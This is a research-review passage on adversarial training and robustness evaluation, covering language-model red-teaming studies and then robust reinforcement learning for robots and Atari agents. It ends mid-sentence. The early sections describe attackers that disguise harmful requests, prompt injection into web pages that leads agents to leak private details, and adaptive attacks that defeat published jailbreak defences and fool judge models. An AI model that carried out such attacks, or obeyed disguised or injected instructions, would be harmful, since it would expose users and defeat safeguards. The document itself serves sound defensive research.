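*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares fixed attackers with attackers that learn. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Half of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

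A separate classifier decides whether the request and the response are harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker and the defender can both reason privately before they write. The table gives results for a model with 14 billion parameters. The first three rows show how often it gave a harmful response to requests from three public test sets, so lower is better. The last row is its win rate against GPT-4o's answers to ordinary requests. Two versions of the model also practised ordinary conversation during training.

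| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks and conversation | Self-play and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary requests | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play alone produced the safest model but badly damaged its ordinary answers. Adding conversation practice restored those answers, but self-play's advantage over fixed attacks then shrank, and it disappeared on DAN. These test sets are also fixed, and the training requests came from WildJailbreak.

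Three attack methods that adapt to the model are a harder test. PAIR, which revises its prompt after each failure, succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time against the original model and 10.8 per cent after self-play with conversation practice. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned general defences instead of overfitting to particular formats. But they compared self-play only with the original model, not with training on fixed attacks, and none of the three methods trains a new attacker against the finished model.

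They also proved that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. A defender can guarantee itself a score of zero by always refusing. If any prompt led to a negative score at equilibrium, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing, so the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means that the scoring model judges the response safe, and training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Self-RedTeam updates both roles together, and simultaneous updates left players easy to exploit in rock-paper-scissors.

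### A population of past attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a population of attackers on agents that use web pages. The method, ARLAS, gives the agent a task and invented private details, such as a password. The attacker adds text to the page and wins if the agent reveals any of the details. Each training iteration adds the current attacker to the population, and the agent trains against attackers chosen at random from that population. The attacker trains only against the latest agent.

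The researchers tested the agent from each training method against the attacker from each method on unseen web tasks. The ARLAS agent leaked the least on average. Agents trained against only the latest attacker, or against a frozen model that revised its failed attacks, leaked more, though less than the original model. Like a swap test, this comparison does not include new attackers trained against the finished agents.

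They then tried the agents on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with different tasks and attacks:

| Training of the agent (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Frozen attacker | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Latest attacker only, learning from stored episodes | 5.4% | 26.2% |
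| All attackers so far (ARLAS) | 5.4% | 25.8% |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a population is critical. But the method in the fifth row, adapted from earlier work called SPAG, matched ARLAS without a population, which weakens that conclusion. The differences are also small in absolute terms. As with populations of attackers for robots, the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training method.

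On the web tasks, ARLAS agents faced attackers from the same stage of training, and attacks succeeded more often at later stages. The agent was improving against older attackers, but the newest attacker was still finding weaknesses when training stopped.

### Does co-training keep attacks varied?

A varied attacker should make overfitting less likely, so several studies measure how much its attacks differ. The usual method turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distances between pairs. ARLAS uses

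D = (1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ [1 − cos(eⱼ, eₖ)],

where n is the number of attacks, eⱼ and eₖ are two embeddings, and the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. D rose throughout ARLAS training. But the calculation includes attacks from all iterations so far, so it can rise even if each attacker is repetitive. Suppose every attacker writes a single attack over and over, and the attacks of different attackers have a cosine of zero. D is then 0 after one iteration, 0.5 after two and 0.8 after five. That may be enough variety for an agent that trains against the whole population, but it doesn't show that any one attacker is varied.

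Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained through self-play with one trained against a frozen defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse, as measured by embeddings. GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic 86 per cent of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30 per cent of the time.

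A study from November 2026 found no such advantage. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes training in rounds of two attacker updates followed by one defender update. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that the average distance between attacks with the same goal fell from 0.211 to 0.109 with a learning defender and to 0.108 with a frozen one. Late in training, attacks that didn't use the most common opening words still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker had largely dropped approaches that worked.

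The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues used one network for both roles, started from a wide range of requests, and compared attacks across different goals. In any case, co-training alone doesn't reliably keep attacks varied.

Training an attacker against many defenders may help more. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Early versions trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found against one often failed on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

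OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in scenarios left out of training, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. On other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had held back, the model's resistance rate ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent. These are demanding tests of generalisation to new situations, but GPT-Red was in effect the model's training attacker. Although it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, it had trained only against earlier models. A test equivalent to the Go one would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself.

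### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how much testing with a fixed set of attacks can miss. It re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

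Three of the defences had trained a model on existing attacks. One of these, Meta SecAlign, let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues blame overfitting to small attack sets and argue that training helps only when it includes a search for new attacks. But Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective to withstand adaptive attacks, still failed in every case they tried.

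Automated attackers also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent, while the more than 500 participants in a contest together succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for a trained attacker is therefore weak evidence of safety unless skilled people have also tried. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in newer models.

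### No agreed budget and no worst-case bound

A robot's attack budget puts every attacker under the same limit. The rules of Go limit an attacker's moves but not how much it may learn, so Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computation needed to train an attacker that reaches a chosen win rate. The attacker may use no more computation per move than the program it plays against.

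Training an attacker to win 50 per cent of its games requires at most as much computation as training the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games. Each attacker found that needs less computation lowers this upper bound. Failed attacks cannot establish a lower bound, however many there are, just as they cannot for a robot's worst-case return.

Language models have no comparable standard. Studies may differ in whether they limit where the attacker can write, the length of the text or the number of attempts, and the results depend heavily on these choices. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker allowed a hundred attempts has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

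Text also lacks a useful equivalent of the box around a robot's readings. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a limit on the number of changed words doesn't limit the change in meaning. Such a limit would also exclude paraphrases that change every word but keep the meaning. Convex relaxation can bound a robot's motor commands across the whole box, but no similar method gives a useful bound on a language model's behaviour across all the texts an attacker might write.

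For language models, even the quantity to be bounded is uncertain, because the score often comes from another model's judgement of whether a response is harmful, whereas a robot's simulator calculates its reward exactly. Nasr and colleagues found that these judge models can also be fooled, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

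## Disturbances the training attacker could not have made

An attack budget makes tests on robots comparable, but a policy may cope with every false reading that the budget allows and still fall on a wet floor. When researchers call a robust policy general, they may mean any of three things, from narrow to wide:

| What changes in the test | Example for a PA-ATLA policy on Walker2d | What a large loss suggests |
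|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A new PA-AD attacker with a budget of 0.05 | Overfitting to the training attacker |
| The attack algorithm | An SA-RL attacker with a budget of 0.05 | Overfitting to PA-AD attackers |
| The threat model | Readings off by 0.10, or a slippery floor | Training didn't prepare the policy for this |

Failing outside the threat model doesn't by itself show that a policy overfit to an attack algorithm, because even an optimal worst-case return applies only to attackers the threat model permits. In the wind example, crouching gives the robot the best possible worst case against north and south winds, but a gust from behind might still knock it over.

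Running the same test on an ordinary policy helps identify the cause of a failure. If both policies fail, robust training didn't cause the weakness. If only the robust one fails, its training probably did harm, perhaps by improving resistance to one kind of disturbance while weakening resistance to another. Researchers could blame the attack algorithm only if they also showed that a different algorithm with the same threat model avoids the harm.

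### Brightness, blur and rotation in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made this comparison for Atari agents. The first tests used ordinary agents in five games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. Korkmaz altered the images in six ways that required no knowledge of the policy:

- shifting the image by one or two pixels in at least one direction
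- rotating it by 1.4 to 5 degrees
- blurring it, by giving each pixel the median value of a block 3 or 5 pixels wide
- tilting the perspective, which moved the corners by a distance of up to 1 to 3
- adding compression artefacts
- changing brightness and contrast.

Damage is the loss of score divided by the largest possible loss, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the lowest score the game allows. Most changes severely reduced the ordinary agents' scores. Rotating BankHeist by 1.4 degrees, for example, reduced the score to 2, a damage of 0.997.

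Korkmaz then applied the same changes to agents trained with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a version of SA-DQN:

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
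| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The changes were too large to separate the agents: nearly every agent's performance collapsed, so these numbers don't show that ordinary agents are more robust. The one large difference favours robust training, since blur hardly affected the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist.

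Korkmaz's stronger evidence comes from varying the size of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the robust agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent's. Ordinary agents also did better than robust ones over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression.

These results don't contradict a certificate for small changes, because most of the changes tested are much larger than the training budgets of 1 brightness step (out of 255) per pixel for SA-DQN and 3 for RADIAL. The brightness test starts just outside RADIAL's budget and ends at nearly seven times it. The BankHeist setting in the table multiplies brightness by 1.2 and adds 40, which turns a value of 100 into 160. Even a one-pixel shift can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object.

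Korkmaz argues that a per-pixel limit is the wrong way to measure the size of a change to an image, and uses a perceptual distance instead. This distance compares how an image-recognition network responds to two images, and it tracks how different they look to people. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and change, the change was smaller by this measure than an optimised attack on the same game. That is a good reason to want agents that tolerate such changes, but SA-DDQN and RADIAL were never trained for them.

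The brightness result still counts against robust training, because the ordinary agent coped with the change. Overfitting to a training attacker can't explain it, since neither method trains one. Korkmaz suggests that training against pixel attacks, which mostly add fine detail, leaves agents more vulnerable to changes over broad areas, such as brightness. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur fits this explanation. But RADIAL failed under blur in BankHeist, and both methods failed under compression, which also affects fine detail.

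### Untried disturbances within the budget

Some disturbances seem new but lie within the ordinary threat model. Wind seldom reverses from one instant to the next, whereas the usual budget lets an attacker raise a reading by ε at one step and lower it by ε at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied attackers that have to change course gradually. If pₜ is the disturbance at step t, it must satisfy both

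‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄,

where ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε. On Walker2d, this means that an error can change by only 0.01 per step and takes ten steps to go from +0.05 to −0.05.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a growing pool of policies and a growing pool of attackers, an approach adapted from Lanctot and colleagues. The Nash equilibrium between the pools determines how often each member serves as an opponent in training.

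Liang and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished policy and reported the median of ten training seeds. Under linked attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the best earlier method's. The table shows a variant in which the limit applies to the average of the past ten disturbances.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
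|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

PA-ATLA and WocaR did worse than GRAD, but their returns didn't collapse. On Walker2d, the 2022 WocaR paper reported returns under ordinary PA-AD of 2,248 for PA-ATLA and 2,722 for WocaR, only about 100 points higher than under these disturbances. On the other robots that both papers tested, returns under these disturbances ranged from 13 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher than under ordinary PA-AD. The comparison is rough because the two papers may not have tested the same policies. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for the ATLA methods, so its lead may partly reflect longer training.

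Linked disturbances also obey the ordinary budget, so the best linked attacker can't do more damage than the best ordinary one. A policy that fails under linked attacks therefore has a low worst-case return in the original threat model too. Yet when Liang and colleagues varied the limit ε̄ against a WocaR policy, an attacker with a tight limit of 0.02 did well, and attackers with looser limits did less damage. A looser limit only adds options, so those attackers must have missed more damaging disturbances that they were allowed to use. Testers may therefore find it useful to restrict an attacker, because this can make its search easier.

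Weaker attacks can also reveal overfitting. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned each HalfCheetah policy against a gradient attack of one fixed size, then tested it over a range of sizes. Each policy resisted attacks of the size it had trained with, but it resisted much larger or much smaller ones less well. The threat model excludes larger attacks but includes smaller ones, because an attacker can use less than the maximum size. A policy that fails against smaller attacks has therefore overfitted in the strict sense.

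Policies trained with randomly chosen attack sizes handled a wider range of sizes. The reward-preserving method, which adjusts the attack size in each state, had even higher returns at every size tested. These results come from one robot and three training seeds.

### Training to limit regret

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid tailoring a policy to any particular attack. They define regret as the return without an attack minus the return under attack. Minimising the largest regret would require a search over all attackers, so they minimise a simpler sum:

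C(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ E[C(z′)]

Here z is the observed state, a is the action the policy takes, N(z) is the set of true states that could have produced the observation, z′ is the next observed state, and E is the average over possible next states. An action adds to C if its reward would be much lower in a slightly different state. A driving policy can keep C low by leaving plenty of space around other cars, so that a small error in their positions matters less.

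The formula uses only the immediate reward in the neighbouring states and assumes that the next state follows from the observed one, so it can miss a mistake whose harm comes later. A policy that earns nothing in any state would also score a perfect zero. To make one version less cautious, Belaire and colleagues trained another network to switch between the low-regret action and the ordinary best action.

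They tested the methods on a motorway task with attackers that learned to shift the reported positions of nearby vehicles. Each policy faced its own attacker, which on average could alter readings by up to about 20 per cent more than the policies had trained for. RAD-PPO, their method for PPO, does not train an attacker, while RAD-CHT trains against a series of increasingly capable ones.

| Policy | No attack | Learned attacker | PGD |
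|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary PPO | 22.8 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

The regret-based policies lost almost nothing. RADIAL and WocaR used DQN on this task, and ordinary PPO resisted the learned attacker much better than ordinary DQN, so part of RAD-PPO's lead over them may come from PPO. But RAD-PPO also beat ordinary PPO by 7 points, which the choice of learning algorithm can't explain.

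In a smaller test, an attacker intervened only at selected moments. It changed RADIAL's action in 5 per cent of its attempts and RAD-CHT's in 60 per cent, yet RADIAL scored 4.2 and RAD-CHT 20.1. Ranking the agents by how often their actions changed would therefore have put them in the wrong order. An agent that keeps its distance from other cars can take some wrong actions without crashing, whereas one that drives close to them may crash after a single mistake.

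The evidence on the simulated robots is weaker. Belaire and colleagues tested them only against MaxDiff and PGD, which choose each false reading separately, and not against SA-RL or PA-AD attackers. Under MaxDiff on Walker2d, RAD-PPO and WocaR scored almost the same, at 3,922 and 3,928.

Their Atari results also conflict with Korkmaz's. In BankHeist, a learned attacker that shifted the image up or down by several pixels reduced RADIAL's score from 1,349 to 997. In Korkmaz's test, a constant shift of one pixel in each direction destroyed RADIAL's score. The results may conflict because the agents differed or because the researchers applied the shift at different stages of image processing. Until someone runs both tests on the same agent, neither result should count as typical of RADIAL.

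### Disturbances of several kinds

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that most robustness research deals with observation attacks. *RoAd-RL* points out that evaluation is also fragmented, which makes results for different disturbances hard to compare.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which testers can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or physics, separately or together. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. In one test, a language model received an Ant robot's state and reward and chose the false readings given to a PPO policy. These readings harmed the policy's performance more than uniform noise did.

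Gu and colleagues included ATLA in two tests. A robot arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, or lift an object whose position and colour varied together. ATLA was less robust than RSC, a method designed for such misleading correlations. This is only weak evidence about overfitting, because ATLA trains against false readings, not changes to the objects themselves. The disturbances were also present during training, so these tests measure how well each method learns under them, not how well it handles new ones. Gu and colleagues did test PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with noise that was absent from training, and returns fell faster than when training had included the noise.

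GRAD policies were tested under unfamiliar physics. Stiffening a joint lowered the return from 3,482 to 2,692 on Hopper and from 4,359 to 4,204 on Walker2d. Limiting a motor in HalfCheetah's back cut the return much more, from 6,047 to 1,369. GRAD still had higher returns in all three cases than two versions of a method designed for inaccurate physics. Unlike the mass-and-friction tests of policies trained against populations of attackers, this comparison didn't include an ordinary policy, so it doesn't show whether training under attack helped.

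#### A four-legged robot

The most realistic test used ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking policy that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground environments. The attacker could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons in simulation. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, a limit much like GRAD's.

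No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing each kind separately would have missed the weakness. False orientation readings combined with hostile commands also made the real robot fall, though not when the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees. The attack was realistic, because the robot's ordinary orientation errors reached almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground.

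Shi and colleagues also ran a test similar to the wind example on a simpler policy. They trained an attacker that could push the simulated robot sideways in only one direction, then fine-tuned the policy against it. A new attacker that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first attacker could not. This does not necessarily mean the policy had overfitted to the first attacker, because that attacker's threat model excluded those pushes.

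Random pushes reveal fewer failures than a learned attacker does. Four standard push tests never toppled the simpler policy in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same maximum force toppled it every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, only three made the robot fall in the five minutes they each had. In contests against language models, however, people found weaknesses that automated attackers missed.

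The attacker's goal mattered too. An attacker rewarded with the negative of the policy's reward, as in SA-RL, made the robot walk poorly but did not make it fall. This robot's reward had many terms for style and efficiency, so an attacker could gain just by making the robot walk badly. Researchers who care about falls may need to reward the attacker for causing them.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the contest policy with the learned attacker present in 5 per cent of cases. A newly trained attacker couldn't make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly fallen under the original policy. These surfaces were outside the attacker's threat model, so the results are encouraging evidence that the policy generalises more widely. But the surface tests were demonstrations without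 success rates, and one attacker's failure is weak evidence of robustness.

### What breadth costs

Adding disturbances to a threat model cannot raise a policy's worst-case return. Training against more disturbances doesn't have to lower the return without an attack, but it often makes a policy more cautious. On HalfCheetah without an attack, RAD-PPO had a return of 4,426, compared with 5,566 for ordinary PPO. Under the MaxDiff attack, RAD-PPO's return was 4,240 and ordinary PPO's was 1,483.

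RAD-PPO gives up 1,140 points in an ordinary episode and gains 2,757 in an attacked one, so it has the higher average return if more than 1,140/(1,140 + 2,757), or 29 per cent, of episodes are attacked. Someone worried about falls might accept the loss even if attacks were much less frequent, because the return doesn't include the cost of a broken robot.

Robust training doesn't always lower natural returns. RAD-PPO had higher natural returns than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, though the ordinary Walker2d policy was weak, with a return of 3,635 compared with 4,472 in the 2021 experiments. GRAD's natural returns were similar to those of the other robust methods.

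How often attacks occur in training may matter as much as their variety. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that a policy can detect a constant attack and become overly cautious instead of correcting its weaknesses. Their attacker can disturb sensor readings and motor commands but is penalised for each attack, so it learns to attack only when the robot is vulnerable. Shi and colleagues likewise kept the share of attacked robots low to avoid excessive caution. After fine-tuning, ANYmal's average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

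## Inspecting behaviour and the network behind it

Two policies can lose the same return under attack for different reasons. If one robot walks at half speed and another walks normally but falls halfway through each episode, both lose about half their return, but only the second would damage itself in the real world. Inspecting behaviour can distinguish these cases and suggest why a policy fails. It can also mislead. The hopping and crouching agents of 2022 might have done so, because the evidence was one pictured agent per method, with no stated prediction of what either gait should withstand.

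### Turning inspection into a test

People should choose their measurements before they watch recordings of a policy, because anyone who already knows it did badly can find fault with almost any gait. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) choose a few properties in advance for agents that play a strategy game, such as who wins or how many penalties the agent incurs, and log them in every episode. They then return to one moment of an unattacked episode, falsify a single reading and let the game continue without further attacks. The attack's impact on a property is the property's final value in this run minus its final value when the game continues from the same moment with a true reading.

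On a walking robot, the same method could show when a gait is vulnerable, for example just as a foot lands, but it takes a lot of simulation. Raising and lowering each of Walker2d's 17 readings at every tenth step of a 1,000-step episode creates 3,400 branches. Each branch has about 500 steps left on average, so the total is about 1.7 million steps, almost as many as Liang and colleagues used to train a WocaR agent.

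A test for overfitting needs recordings of each policy under no attack, under its training attacker, and under new attackers. All the recordings should use the same random seeds and starting positions, so that a lucky start isn't mistaken for a good defence.

Body height is easy to log. For left-right symmetry, a simple measure is

A = |F_L − F_R| / (F_L + F_R),

where F_L and F_R are the total forces that the left and right foot exert on the ground during an episode. A is 0 if the legs share the load equally and 1 if one leg carries everything. The share of time each foot spends on the ground is worth recording too, but a dragged foot can touch the ground without carrying any weight.

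Distance from a fall is harder to define. Walker2d counts as fallen if its torso height h drops below 0.8 or its lean θ exceeds 1 radian in either direction. With a starting height of 1.25, one possible margin is

m = the smaller of (h − 0.8)/0.45 and 1 − |θ|.

An upright robot at the starting height has a margin of 1. Leaning by 0.3 radians reduces the margin to 0.7, and crouching to a height of 1.0 with the torso upright reduces it to 0.44. The crouching robot may still be harder to topple, so researchers should also push the torso with increasing force and record the smallest push that topples the robot.

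Measuring ordinary agents in the same way shows how common a gait is without robust training. This takes many seeds, because even if none of 30 ordinary agents hops, the true share of hoppers could be as high as about 10 per cent.

Human raters can notice things that nobody thought to measure. They should watch randomly chosen clips, filmed from the same angle, without knowing each policy's training method or return. At least two people should rate each clip, because a label such as "unstable" means little if raters disagree about it.

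The last requirement is a prediction that could turn out false. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends a fixed pattern for claims about what an agent has learned: some feature of the scene matters to the network, so the agent has learned to recognise a particular thing, which results in a particular behaviour. A claim about a gait can follow a similar pattern. "The crouch looks safe" is too vague to test, but an afternoon of simulation could disprove the claim that "the crouch lowers the torso, so the robot will survive pushes at least 20 per cent stronger than upright robots can".

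### An invented one-legged walker

Suppose a team trains 30 Walker2d agents with alternating training and 30 with ordinary PPO. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The team counts an agent as a hopper if A is above 0.8 without an attack, and finds twelve hoppers among the robust agents and four among the ordinary ones. If the method made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time. Alternating training therefore probably produces more hoppers, but that alone isn't evidence of overfitting.

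Before training any new attackers, the team writes down its explanation: the policy hops to avoid the weight shifts that its training attacker exploited. New attackers should therefore do much more damage to hoppers than to walkers, mostly by making them land badly. The average returns of the robust agents are:

| Robust agents | No attack | Training attacker | Strongest new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
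| 12 hoppers | 4,200 | 3,900 | 1,400 |
| 18 walkers | 4,300 | 3,700 | 3,100 |

The overfitting gap is 2,500 for the hoppers and 600 for the walkers. To check that the hoppers' training attackers weren't just weak, the team tries them on walkers from other seeds, and the attackers cut the return from 4,300 to 2,600. The recordings show that most of the hoppers' falls begin within a few steps of landing. Together, these results would be good evidence that the hoppers overfitted.

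If the hoppers had kept 3,100 under new attackers, their gait would have been odd but harmless. If both groups had dropped to 1,400, the method would have had a weakness largely unrelated to hopping.

Even with the numbers in the table, the hop may not cause the poor defence, since a training run that goes badly early on could produce both. The team could test this by continuing to train six of the hoppers with a small bonus for sharing weight between the legs, and the other six for just as long without the bonus. If only the first six start to walk and then withstand new attackers better, the hop was probably part of the weakness. With six agents in each group, only a large difference would be convincing.

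### Interpretable and general are separate properties

A policy is interpretable if people can work out its strategy by watching it and predict what it will do next. It is general if it holds up against disturbances that it didn't train with. A policy can have either property without the other:

| | Holds up in new conditions | Fails in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to understand** | The robot that crouches in wind from either side | The humanoid runner that heads straight for the finish line |
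| **Hard to understand** | A wheeled robot that keeps sending extreme commands | An Amidar agent that relies on the score display |

The crouching robot is from the invented wind example, and the runner is the one that lost most of its games to an attacker lying on the ground.

Amidar is an Atari game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues changed the score displayed on the screen, which has no effect on the game. When they scrambled it or kept resetting it to zero, the agent earned fewer points, usually because it died early. Someone watching the agent play ordinary games would have had no reason to suspect that the displayed score affected its play.

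The wheeled robot comes from *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020). It had learned to drive to a goal, and the attacker added disturbances to its commands to steer it to a different place. Lee and colleagues trained 20 policies with different seeds and a new attacker against each. The more often a policy sent commands at the limits of −1 and 1, the less reward its attacker earned.

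This resistance is real, but a person wouldn't recognise the strategy behind it as careful driving. Lee and colleagues compare such policies to on-off controllers and warn that they wear out machinery. The clipping loophole, which Vinitsky and colleagues closed by limiting commands and disturbances separately, may be part of the explanation. The advantage might disappear under their rule.

The advantage probably wouldn't extend to false readings either. An on-off policy has to switch between −1 and 1 somewhere, and near that point a tiny error in a reading can reverse the command. Lee and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in which smoother policies resisted observation attacks better. So the extreme policies generalise to new attackers of one kind, but perhaps not to other kinds of attack.

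Their result also bears on a proposal to show users a policy's critical states, the states in which its choice of action matters most. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) tentatively argues that people shouldn't trust a policy that performs well if its critical states make no sense, because it probably won't cope with situations outside its training. That suspicion is reasonable and applies to the hop as well, but the wheeled robot shows that it can be wrong for at least some disturbances.

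### Activations, masking and weights

The network may provide more evidence if movement alone is inconclusive. Gleave and colleagues examined the activations of their humanoid victims, which are the numbers a network's internal units produce as it processes an observation. Each victim's network had two layers of 64 units, so it produced 128 activations per time step. The researchers recorded activations for 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a combination of 20 overlapping bell-shaped distributions. They then used the model to calculate the likelihood of the victims' activations against other opponents.

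The attackers produced the least likely activations. But opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, although they rarely won in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid Sumo, even some normal opponents produced activations as unusual as those from random opponents. Unusual activations are therefore a poor way to detect attackers, because harmless opponents produce them too. They could still help compare a policy's training attacker with new attackers. If only the new ones produced unfamiliar activations, the training attacker probably left some situations unexplored, though the policy might handle those situations well.

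Masking gives stronger evidence because it changes the network's input. For example, hiding the attacker's position from the runner showed that the attack worked through the runner's observations.

The same test would suit the invented hopper. Six of Walker2d's 17 readings are the angles and speeds of the idle leg's joints. The team could hold these at typical values while a new attacker falsifies the rest. If the robot stops falling, the attack depended on the idle leg's readings. The team would also need to run the masked policy without an attack, because missing information alone can make a robot stumble.

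*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) shows why a policy's dependence on an input can't always be read from its weights without such experiments. A robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moves about on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human can't interfere, so the robot has no reason to take the human's position into account. A perfect episode scores almost 6 points, and each step subtracts 0.005.

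Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, then trained three attackers against each robot, with the attacker controlling the human. Some attackers made the robot freeze by keeping the human near the edge of the map. The average return fell by up to 126 per cent, to below zero. A robot that picks up one box and then stands still for the rest of the 500 steps gains 1 point and loses 2.5, so it finishes with −1.5.

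The first layer of the robot's network still gave weight to the human's position after training, but this may not explain the weakness. Lim and Soh then trained robots alongside a human that wandered more widely, walking 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning. These robots' networks also gave weight to the human's position, yet the robots earned an average of between 5.27 and 5.60 against every attacker in the test. A large weight in the first layer doesn't have to affect the action, because later layers can cancel it. Lim and Soh suspect that the second group had learned to respond correctly to more positions, but they didn't test this.

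### Directions of instability

Gradients are more informative than weights because they take the whole network into account. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses them to map where Atari agents are persistently sensitive. For each screen image, the method calculates a gradient g, the direction of pixel changes that makes the agent's preferred action less likely most quickly. It combines the gradients from n images into a matrix

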